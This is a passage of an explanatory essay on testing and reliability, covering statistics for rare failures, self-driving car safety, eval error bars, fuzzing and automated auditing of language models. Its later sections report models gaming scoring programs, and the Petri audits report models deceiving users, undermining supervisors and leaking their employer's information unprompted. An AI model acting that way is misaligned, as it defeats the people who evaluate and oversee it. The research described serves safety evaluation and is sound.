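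| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

As with the workshop's components, the 95% is a property of the test. The probability that this particular system is bad also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest cases to support a limit, but it often rejects good systems. A system that fails once in 200 cases has half the failure rate that the 1% limit allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. The tester can allow one failure if she runs 473 cases, or two if she runs 628. She has to choose the plan in advance, because adding more cases after every failure until the results look good will raise the chance of passing a bad system above 5%.

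She may also want to limit the risk of rejecting a good system. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula for this. If a good system fails in 0.5% of cases and a bad one in 1%, keeping the chance of either error to no more than 5% takes about 3,130 cases, more than ten times the 299.

### Where testing runs out

Some requirements are far stricter than 1%. The usual requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, though this formally excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini think this figure is not unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

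By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to support this limit, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used an example ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails once in ten billion hours on average. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, the tester would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

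Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, noted an exception for programs that receive inputs infrequently. The amount of testing needed depends on how many inputs the program receives, not how many hours it runs. A flight-control program receives about ten inputs a second or more, so it needs a great many tests, and a tester can do little to reduce that rate. But if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, they estimated that testing would take 16 days. They warned that this figure is optimistic, because slow systems usually do more work per input and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

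Computers are now so cheap that testers can simulate far more use than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but think it moves the doubt to the test equipment and the verdict rule. If the program that checks the answers is based on the same misreading of the specification as the program under test, a billion passes will not reveal the mistake.

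Another approach is to use a reliability growth model, which estimates the present failure rate from the history of failures and repairs. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total time on test grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. This is probably because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair removes a fault that causes failures less often. A repair can also introduce a new fault. For a critical system, the tester therefore needs a long failure-free run after the last repair.

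How much does such a run promise? Littlewood and Strigini worked out an answer for an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate, which they represent by a particular Bayesian prior. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should give the system a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. To give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours, she must already have seen it run for a billion without failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a different way of representing the observer's ignorance would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

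Littlewood and Strigini reject some engineers' conclusion that nobody should put numbers on software reliability, because the alternative is to follow a list of good practices without knowing how much they help. They also argue that the limit on the reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how many tests somebody will pay for, so it isn't fixed at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise holds that engineers can quantify reliability in some cases but probably not all, and that an engineer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

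Another option is to accept less reliable software. Bishop, of City University London and the firm Adelard, argues that engineers can claim more safety than their tests alone support if something outside the software can stop a failure from becoming an accident. They can also account for developers correcting faults found in service. If a separate safeguard independently catches 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, the software can fail a hundred times as often for the same number of accidents. Testers must then test the safeguard too, but they can measure a failure rate of one in a hundred.

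### How many miles?

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they do no worse. The same formula, with each mile as a test case, gives 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

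That is the best case. If the cars do kill people at the human rate, and the tester wants to estimate this rate to within 20%, she has to see about 96 deaths. This takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The safer the cars are, the longer she has to wait for enough deaths.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million injury-free miles would be enough. A real fleet is unlikely to drive that far without an injury, but a company can still compare injury rates long before it can compare death rates. At the end of 2015, Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare either.

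Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show driverless cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that nobody might be able to gauge their safety accurately until very many of them were on the road, which is roughly what happened.

### Waymo's record

Google's project became the company Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March. It compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo counted 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. Its update at 170 million miles gave similar figures of 92%,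 82% and 83%.

Waymo's cars are tested on whatever they meet during passengers' trips, not on cases drawn from a profile. On its safety hub, a public page of crash data, Waymo divides the number of crashes by the miles driven with no human at the wheel and compares the result with a human benchmark for surface streets.

The Waymo charts show 95% confidence intervals for the crash rates, and the crash counts give a rough idea of how wide these are. One edition of the Waymo hub lists 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 87 fewer than the benchmark predicts, which implies about seven crashes instead of 94. If crashes occur independently and the benchmark is exact, a count of seven is compatible with a long-run average between about three and 14. The reduction would then be between 85% and 97%, which is a wide range, but even 85% would be a large improvement.

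However, the benchmark is inexact because people do not report every crash to the police. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of all crashes. Serious injuries are harder to overlook, but the comparison for minor crashes depends on how the analyst corrects for the unreported ones.

According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Comparing them with human drivers in the same cities partly answers this objection, but the result does not show how the cars would perform on a country road in snow. Most of the analysis also comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the outcome. However, Quartz notes that the research, which includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer reviewed, and that Waymo must report its crashes to the federal authorities. An earlier Waymo study, which the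 journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted, covered 56.7 million miles and found 82% to 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

These results do not yet show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate for human drivers, about 2.4 people would have died in 220 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have a 9% chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record of no deaths would not have settled the question. The national rate also covers motorways and country roads, which makes it only a rough standard for city streets. The evidence on serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely only if we assume that fewer serious injuries mean fewer deaths.

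### Error bars on a language model's score

Developers of language models usually test them on a fixed set of questions and publish the percentage right. For a long time, many didn't report how uncertain this percentage was. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate the uncertainty by treating the questions as a random sample from a large imaginary pool of similar questions. The standard error of a score s on n independent questions is then √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, this is 1.26 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, from 77.5% to 82.5%.

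The questions are often not independent. A reading test may have 100 passages with ten questions on each, and a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several of its questions wrong. In the extreme case, the model gets all ten questions on each passage right or all ten wrong, so the tester has effectively tried only 100 cases, and the interval widens from ±2.5 to ±7.8 points. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly the answers within a group are correlated. On some popular benchmarks, he found they were more than three times as large as standard errors that treat the questions as independent.

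When two models answer the same questions, the tester can do better than compare two separate intervals. Suppose model A gets 82% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 80%. As separate samples, the difference is 2 ± 3.4 points and could easily be luck. But if they disagree on only 60 questions, of which A gets 40 right and B gets 20, the difference is 2 ± 1.5 points. The questions that both models find easy or hard cancel out. (This again assumes that the questions are independent.)

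Miller's simple formula fails for small tests and near-perfect scores. If a model gets 50 out of 50 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester now knew that it never fails. By the rule of three, it could still fail about 6% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) therefore advise against methods of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, in a paper whose title begins *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual intervals for large samples.)

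An agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps, adds further dependence. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to identify their assumptions. One assumption is that behaviour repeats well enough for testers to average over trials. In an agent, each output becomes the next input, so variation at one step affects all the later ones. An agent that keeps a memory also changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has changed its software. Richard and colleagues propose making narrower claims about limited missions, measuring how much runs differ, and setting conditions under which test results expire.

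Sifakis's worry about where the sample comes from applies here too. Error bars describe only the uncertainty about Miller's imaginary pool of questions, which may not resemble what users ask. They also don't account for questions the model saw in training.

### What counts as a success

The choice of verdict rule can matter far more than sampling error. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on the verdict rule.

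The longest is more than twenty times the shortest because the rules for judging runs differ. A model can get a task marked as solved by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. If a tester counts such a run as a failure, she measures how often the model does the task as its author intended. If she leaves it out, she measures how well the model does when it doesn't exploit flaws, though perhaps on an easier selection of tasks, since models may be more likely to exploit flaws on hard ones. If she counts it as a success, she measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program by any means.

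The first rule is the natural choice for someone who wants to hand over work, because a faked result is useless to her. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are not precise. A model that succeeds half the time is rarely good enough to rely on, so she would need the horizon at a 95% or 99% success rate, which is bound to be much shorter.

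### Using what the tester already knows

All these calculations depend on assumptions that rarely hold fully in practice. Tests share equipment, data and test authors, so their results are correlated. The usage profile also shifts as users find new things to do with a system. One might therefore conclude that the 95% figure has no real basis.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor needs a prior, which states how probable she finds every possible failure rate before the tests begin. Few people have such detailed opinions, and picking a smooth curve for convenience can make the result look too good. A group of reliability researchers that includes Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao has worked on an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only an opinion or two that she can defend. Of all the priors that fit these opinions, the method uses the one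 that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose her only opinion is that the system is free of faults with probability θ. She wants to claim that the failure rate is no higher than some limit L. The worst place to put the remaining probability, 1 − θ, is just above L. A system there breaks the claim, but it passes more tests than any worse system would. After n passes, her confidence in the claim is therefore at least

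θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n)

| Prior probability that the system has no faults | Passes needed for 95% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 512 |
| 50% | 293 |
| 90% | 75 |

If she starts at even odds, she needs almost the same number of passes as with the classical method. With a 90% prior, she needs only a quarter as many. With a 95% prior, she needs none, because her prior opinion alone gives her enough confidence.

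Zhao, Robu, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied a version of the method to self-driving cars. In this version, the assessor needs to believe only that the design has probably met some safety goal, not that it is perfect. For example, if she is 90% sure beforehand that a car causes at most a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, about 76 million miles without a death would make her 95% sure that it causes no more deaths than they do, compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles.

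The method can also account for doubt about whether the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2023) find that assessments which assume independence can be extremely optimistic. Suppose, as a simplified example, that there is a 10% chance that the tests are so alike that if one passes, all the others will too. An assessor who starts with a 90% belief that the system is fault-free then needs 88 passes instead of 75 to reach the same confidence. One who starts at 50% can never get beyond 91% confidence, however many tests she runs, because a long run of passes may only mean that she has repeated the same test.

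This seems a good answer to the objection about independence, since it quantifies the doubt. It is a weaker answer to the objection about the profile. If no situation becomes more than twice as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can at most double, and the tester can allow for that. But no such limit applies if the system meets situations that never came up in the tests.

The prior opinion also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. Starting from ignorance, they put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a 90% prior requires eight successes in a row. Success here means that the product met its reliability target. If the target is very strict, it takes years of use to find out whether the product met it. The new project also has to be similar to the old ones, and nobody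 has a good measure of similarity for software.

Formal proofs and careful development are another possible source. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe such work as evidence that a program has no faults, not that it has a particular low failure rate, which is the form of opinion that θ expresses. But they complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed an experiment to check whether confidence that a program is fault-free predicts failure-free operation.

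An assessor can hardly start by believing that a neural network has no faults. Wiesbrock assumes that such systems will always make some mistakes. The assessor would instead have to argue that the failure rate is probably below some target, and the best evidence may be the service record of an earlier version. Waymo has such a record, but to use it for the next version of its software, the company would also need grounds for thinking that the new version is no worse than the old one. A developer with a new kind of system has no such record, and may have no way to build one that covers the rarest failures except by putting the system into use.

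## Testing to find faults that the designer can repair

A tester who wants confidence in a system hopes that it will pass. A designer who wants to improve it has more use for a failure, because a failure gives her something to repair. Glenford Myers built his textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) on this idea. In the section called *The Psychology of Testing*, he defines testing as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors". (His "errors" are faults, the features of a program that cause failures.)

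In the third edition, Myers (2012) reverses the usual idea of success by calling a test successful when it finds errors that somebody can fix. A run in which the program does everything right has therefore achieved nothing. He argues that people steer towards their goals, so a tester who sets out to show that a program works will drift towards cases that it handles well. The *Software Testing* chapter of SWEBOK, a guide to software engineering, defines testing more neutrally, as checking that a program behaves as expected in a finite set of cases.

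Myers's goal also changes which cases are worth trying. Lecture notes from Old Dominion University (2014) give the example of a program where 85% of users' inputs are for transactions, 14% for balancing and 1% for the year-end report. A tester who follows this operational profile tries the year-end report once in every hundred cases. A tester looking for faults might spend half her time on it, because hardly anyone has run that code before. She can't then estimate a failure rate from her results, because she chose the cases for their difficulty.

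*Testing*, another set of notes from the same university, calls it "a bit silly" to count only fault-revealing tests as successful when a program has run large numbers of tests without failing. This objection seems right about the word "successful", since a designer who reruns her old tests after a repair is surely glad when they pass. But it doesn't affect Myers's advice about choosing test cases.

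### Groups and boundaries

The simplest way to look for faults is to start from the specification. Suppose a program prices parcels at £4 up to and including 2 kg and £7 from there up to and including 10 kg, and rejects anything heavier. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into groups that the specification treats alike. Here there are four: impossible weights (zero or less), light parcels, medium parcels and parcels that are too heavy.
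2. Choose an ordinary member of each group, such as −1, 1, 5 and 15 kg.
3. Add the values on either side of each boundary: 0 and 0.01 kg, 2.00 and 2.01 kg, 10.00 and 10.01 kg.
4. Write down the correct output for every case before running any of them.

Suppose the programmer typed "less than 2" instead of "at most 2". All four ordinary cases and five of the six boundary cases pass. The parcel of exactly 2.00 kg fails, because the program charges £7 for it. If the tester had picked weights at random between 0 and 20 kg, in steps of 10 grams, she would have picked 2.00 kg about once in 2,000 tries. The failure also helps the designer find the mistake, since few lines of the program can treat 2.00 kg differently from 1.99 kg.

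Step 3 is there in case the program handles some members of a group differently from others. It doesn't help with faults unrelated to the specification's groups, such as one that garbles every thousandth parcel regardless of weight.

*The Art of Software Testing* treats step 4 as essential because a tester who has not decided on the expected answer in advance tends to accept a plausible wrong one. For many programs, though, nobody can carry out this step.

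### Checking without the right answer

Some programs produce output that is hard to check. For a route planner on a large map, for example, checking that a route is the shortest can be as hard as finding it. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running such a program twice, changing the input between runs in a way that has a predictable effect on the output, and comparing the two outputs. On a map without one-way streets, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

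Suppose A and B are 5 km apart by the direct road, A and C are 2 km apart, and C and B are 6 km apart. The planner should keep the shorter of any two routes it finds, but because of a programming mistake it keeps the later one. Going from A to B, it notes the direct road, then tries the way through C and reports 8 km. Going from B to A, it settles on A straight away, as the nearest town to B, and reports 5 km. The two answers differ, so the tester knows that at least one is wrong, even if she has no idea which. (This is the mistake in one of Chen and colleagues' own examples, moved to a smaller map.)

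Chen and colleagues also thought that testers were wasting the tests that passed. Another of their programs looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Given 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25 and 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place, which Myers would call an unsuccessful test. They still assume that the program is faulty, and use the result to choose the next tests, which search for 25's neighbours, 18 and 40. The program reports that neither is in the list, because it skips one number too many whenever it moves to the upper half.

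A test based on a metamorphic relation can miss a fault or fail a correct system. A planner that doubled every distance would still give the same distance both ways, so it would pass. On a map with one-way streets, a correct planner may give two different distances and fail. Someone who knows the subject has to choose the relations, mostly by hand. The method has still spread widely, and *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) lists uses on compilers, automated driving systems and question-answering models.

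### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of machine-made inputs. The verdict rule is usually just that the program must not crash or hang, so nobody needs to know the right outputs. Purely random inputs seldom get far, because most programs reject them at the door. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which a tool called American Fuzzy Lop made popular in the 2010s, learns from each run:

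1. Start with a few sample inputs and a version of the program that records which branches of its code each run takes.
2. Pick a saved input and alter it slightly, for example by replacing one byte.
3. Run the program. If it crashes, report the input. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, save the input.
4. Return to step 2.

Suppose a program crashes on any file that begins with the characters BUG!, and checks those characters one at a time. Four random bytes will match them about once in 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that replaces one of the first four bytes, chosen at random, with a random value will put a B in first place about once in 1,024 tries. The program then checks the second character, which runs a new branch of its code, so the fuzzer saves the file. If the fuzzer always continues from the latest saved file, it needs about 4,100 tries on average to match all four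 characters. The designer can then run the program on the crashing file to reproduce the fault.

The advantage disappears if the program compares all four characters at once, because the fuzzer then reaches no new branch until they are all correct. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would also miss the mistake in the parcel program, which charges the wrong price without any sign of trouble. A tester can partly fix this by adding other verdict rules, including metamorphic relations.

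### Following near misses

New branches are an indirect clue, since a run can take a new branch without coming any nearer to a failure. For some systems, the tester can directly measure how close a run came to failure. If two simulated aircraft come within 3,000 feet of each other in one run and within 900 feet in another, both runs may pass the test, but the second is a much better place to continue the search.

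Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this idea on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it at the time. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the simulator, a search algorithm chose how the pilots flew when they were not following a warning, and it received a score for each run:

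- If the run ended in a near collision, the algorithm earned a fixed reward.
- If it ended without one, the algorithm lost points equal to the distance by which the aircraft had missed each other.
- At every step along the way, it also received the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvre it had chosen, so unlikely manoeuvres cost it more.

The score uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Two manoeuvres that each have a one in ten chance carry the same penalty as a single manoeuvre with a one in a hundred chance. The algorithm therefore searches first for a near collision, then for a more likely one. Without the probability term, it could return absurd cases. As Lee and colleagues point out, a tester can nearly always make a self-driving car crash by having an oncoming car swerve into its lane at the last moment.

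The testers had ACAS X only as finished software whose internal state they could not see, so they could not save the simulation at a promising moment and return to it. The algorithm instead chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the algorithm could replay a flight up to any point and then try a different continuation. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many continuations and returns most often to those that have scored well, while still sometimes trying those it has explored less.

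Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 rounds of search each, and found near collisions in 18. This 18% is not a failure rate, because the search algorithm was steering the aircraft towards near collisions. In almost six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about one in 5,700. In the other 82 encounters that were searched, a near collision may have been impossible from the starting positions, or the search may have missed it.

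The 18 cases were useful because they showed how the system fails. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to a first warning, so a pilot began to climb while below the other aircraft. In others, the pilot first flew opposite to the direction the system had advised, which pilots do not normally do.

Somebody still needs to judge the results of a search that scores likelihood. Lee and colleagues considered one near collision, which combined a fast turn with a steep descent, very unlikely in real operation. But their statistical model gave it a probability density about twelve times that of one of the more plausible crossing cases.

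The same team also ran ACAS X side by side with its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the algorithm for runs in which only ACAS X failed. A designer can use this to check whether a new version has introduced weaknesses that the old one lacked. Such weaknesses can exist even when the new version is safer on average, as ACAS X was, with 17% to 54% fewer near collisions in three large sets of simulated encounters.

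### Spread the tests or split them?

All these methods depend on some idea of where the failures are. To see how good that idea has to be, suppose a program has 1,000 equally likely inputs, five of which fail, and the tester can run only 20 tests. If she draws them at random, allowing repeats, her chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%.

Now suppose she suspects a particular group of ten inputs. She runs ten tests there and ten among the other 990.

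| Where the five failing inputs are | 20 tests at random | 10 tests in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All in the group of 10 | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| All among the other 990 | 9.5% | 4.9% |

If she is right, half the inputs in her group fail, and the chance of missing them all is 0.5^10. If she is wrong, only ten of her tests can find a failure. She has much more to gain than to lose, so even a weak suspicion can justify splitting the tests. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that all five failing inputs are in the small group, and otherwise expects them all to be among the other 990. Splitting the tests is then slightly better on average.

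This makes it surprising that Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, found random testing almost as good as partition testing, which takes some tests from every group. They simulated programs with many groups and varied the failure rates. Hamlet and Taylor repeated and extended the experiments in a 1990 paper, and also found that partition testing had little advantage unless some groups failed far more often than others.

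The small example shows why. Suppose a tester divides the inputs into two groups of 500, with all five failures in one group. Running ten tests in each group finds a failure with probability 9.56%, compared with 9.54% for 20 random tests. Choosing tests in proportion to the size of each group never does worse than choosing them at random, but it helps little if the groups don't separate failing inputs from passing ones. A tester gains by putting extra tests into a group where more of the inputs fail, and she needs some knowledge of the program to find one.

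The split test also gives little confidence in the program if it finds no failures. Ten passes among the 990 inputs leave a 95% upper limit of 26% on the failure rate for those inputs. Twenty random passes would have given a limit of 14% for the whole program.

### Do more repairs make a system more reliable?

Faults may not all be worth finding, although someone who counts them assumes that they are. Edward Adams of IBM examined this in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), using service records from nine of the company's products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use on one machine. About 2% would each cause a failure at least once every five years.

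In a product with 1,000 faults in these proportions, the 20 most troublesome faults would each cause at least one failure every five years, or at least four a year in total. The 333 most obscure faults would together cause about one failure every 15 years. Repairing all 333 would therefore prevent fewer failures than repairing any one of the 20.

Repairing the obscure faults could even make the product worse. Each repair prevents one failure every 5,000 years. If one repair in a hundred introduces a new fault that causes a failure every five years, the repairs add, on average, ten times as many failures as they prevent.

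Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, proposed judging a testing method by how reliable the program is after the designer has repaired everything the tests found. They compared "debug testing", which looks for faults, with "operational testing", which draws test cases from the operational profile. In their simple models, either method could produce the more reliable program.

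A program with just two faults is enough to show this. Assume that every repair works and that the faults don't interact.

| | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure per use | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that one operational test finds it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that one debug test finds it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

After 100 tests, the debug tester has found 1.10 faults on average and the operational tester only 0.63. But the operational tester has reduced the expected failure rate from 1% to 0.37%, and the debug tester only to 0.90%, because she has almost certainly removed the fault that hardly matters and probably missed the common one. If she aimed her tests better, so that each had a 3% chance of finding the common fault, she would reduce the expected failure rate to about 0.05%, well below the operational tester's.

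These averages hide very different possible outcomes. In the first version, the debug tester's 0.90% comes from a 90% chance that the program still fails once in 100 uses and a 10% chance that it almost never fails. Frankl and colleagues found odd distributions like this even in simple models and advised caution about theoretical comparisons.

Operational testing works well here because it tends to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. Once those are repaired, a designer who needs more reliability will usually have to aim her tests at rarer faults. A failure rate also doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. A fault that shows up once in 5,000 years is worth repairing if it can kill somebody, or if an attacker can trigger it deliberately.

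### Auditing language models

Designers of language models face most of these difficulties at once. They have no list of correct replies, users can type anything, and some behaviour they would want to know about may appear only in long and unusual conversations. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used other language models to search for such behaviour.

*Petri* (2025) describes one such tool, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released for anyone to use. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a paragraph in ordinary English describing a situation to try. In one example, a hospital administrator gives the model a patient's file containing a hidden memo, which says that managers will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. A model called the auditor plays the administrator and makes up the files and software tools as the conversation goes on. If the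 model under test refuses something, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach, much as the ACAS X search replayed a flight. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user or self-preservation, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic tried 111 seed instructions on 14 models. To reduce the influence of any one auditor or judge, it used five different models in each role, which produced 555 transcripts for each model tested. Some models deceived users, undermined the people supervising them or helped with harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had the most worrying scores for deceiving users, mostly in extreme scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Anthropic's own model, but the use of other companies' models as judges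 makes the result somewhat easier to trust.

Some of the models also told outsiders, without being asked, about what they took to be their employer's wrongdoing. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models disclosed more often when they were working on their own towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing, and when the company's leaders were involved. They sometimes disclosed even when the files said that the act, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets, was harmless. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the models were partly playing a role in a story.

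An experiment like this is probably the closest a tester can get to locating the fault in such a model, because the model has no equivalent of the line containing "less than 2". The designer can train the model further or change its instructions, and then has to test again to see what else has changed.

Anthropic warns that the judge may also flag harmless behaviour and miss subtle misbehaviour. Some judges marked a transcript as misaligned against explicit instructions in the scoring guide, apparently because they had detected something else worth reporting. Adding scales such as "disappointing behaviour", where they could record it separately, sometimes helped. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 was more lenient than other judges towards OpenAI's models, and o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10.

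Like the 18% for ACAS X, Petri's scores are not failure rates, because they depend on how many of the chosen seed instructions invite a given behaviour. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models with one another.

Later versions were designed to make the scenarios more believable, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together with more careful seed instructions, the filter reduced the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising the test by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the temptations were now so well hidden that some models overlooked them.

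Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. They then measured how often a Petri transcript passed for the real one when paired with a transcript from actual use. In audits for reward hacking (gaming the check instead of doing the task), the share rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, so in this case at least, the earlier, less realistic scenarios don't seem to have distorted the result much.

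According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The third version can run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that a model has in real use. When this version was released in May 2026, Anthropic passed the tool's development to a nonprofit organisation so that the results would not depend on any one AI company (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

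### Forecasting rare behaviour

An auditor that searches hard enough may find behaviour that no user would meet, as Adams's obscure faults suggest. It may also miss behaviour that is certain to turn up once millions of people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate from a small sample how bad the worst cases will be in a much larger sample.

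A model may answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if it is one in a million. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for, say, 1,000 queries. If p is the highest probability one can expect among n queries, they assume that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest measured values and use it to estimate p for larger n.

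Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. As a power of ten, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
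| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A tester who samples one answer to each of the 1,000 queries will very probably see nothing wrong, yet the pattern suggests that real problems will soon appear. Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once.

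Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Low forecasts are more dangerous for a designer than high ones because they suggest that there is nothing to repair.

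In most of these tests, the unwanted behaviour was a particular sentence, because a computer can calculate the probability of a given sentence directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted how many contained a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would draw out that information in more than half of its answers. Sampling like this takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the probability that a single query elicits a behaviour by searching among the patterns of activity inside the model, and suggests using the estimates in forecasts like these.

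The forecasts can also help a designer decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a fixed budget would be better spent on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, not much better than the 54% from always giving the more common answer. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, they were right 79% of the time.

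Jones and colleagues never extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a longer one would have taken millions of queries. They also drew the small and large samples from the same source. Ordinary users may well keep asking the kinds of questions they asked last month, but someone determined to get a dangerous recipe will change the question after every refusal.

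## Testing to find weaknesses that an adversary can exploit

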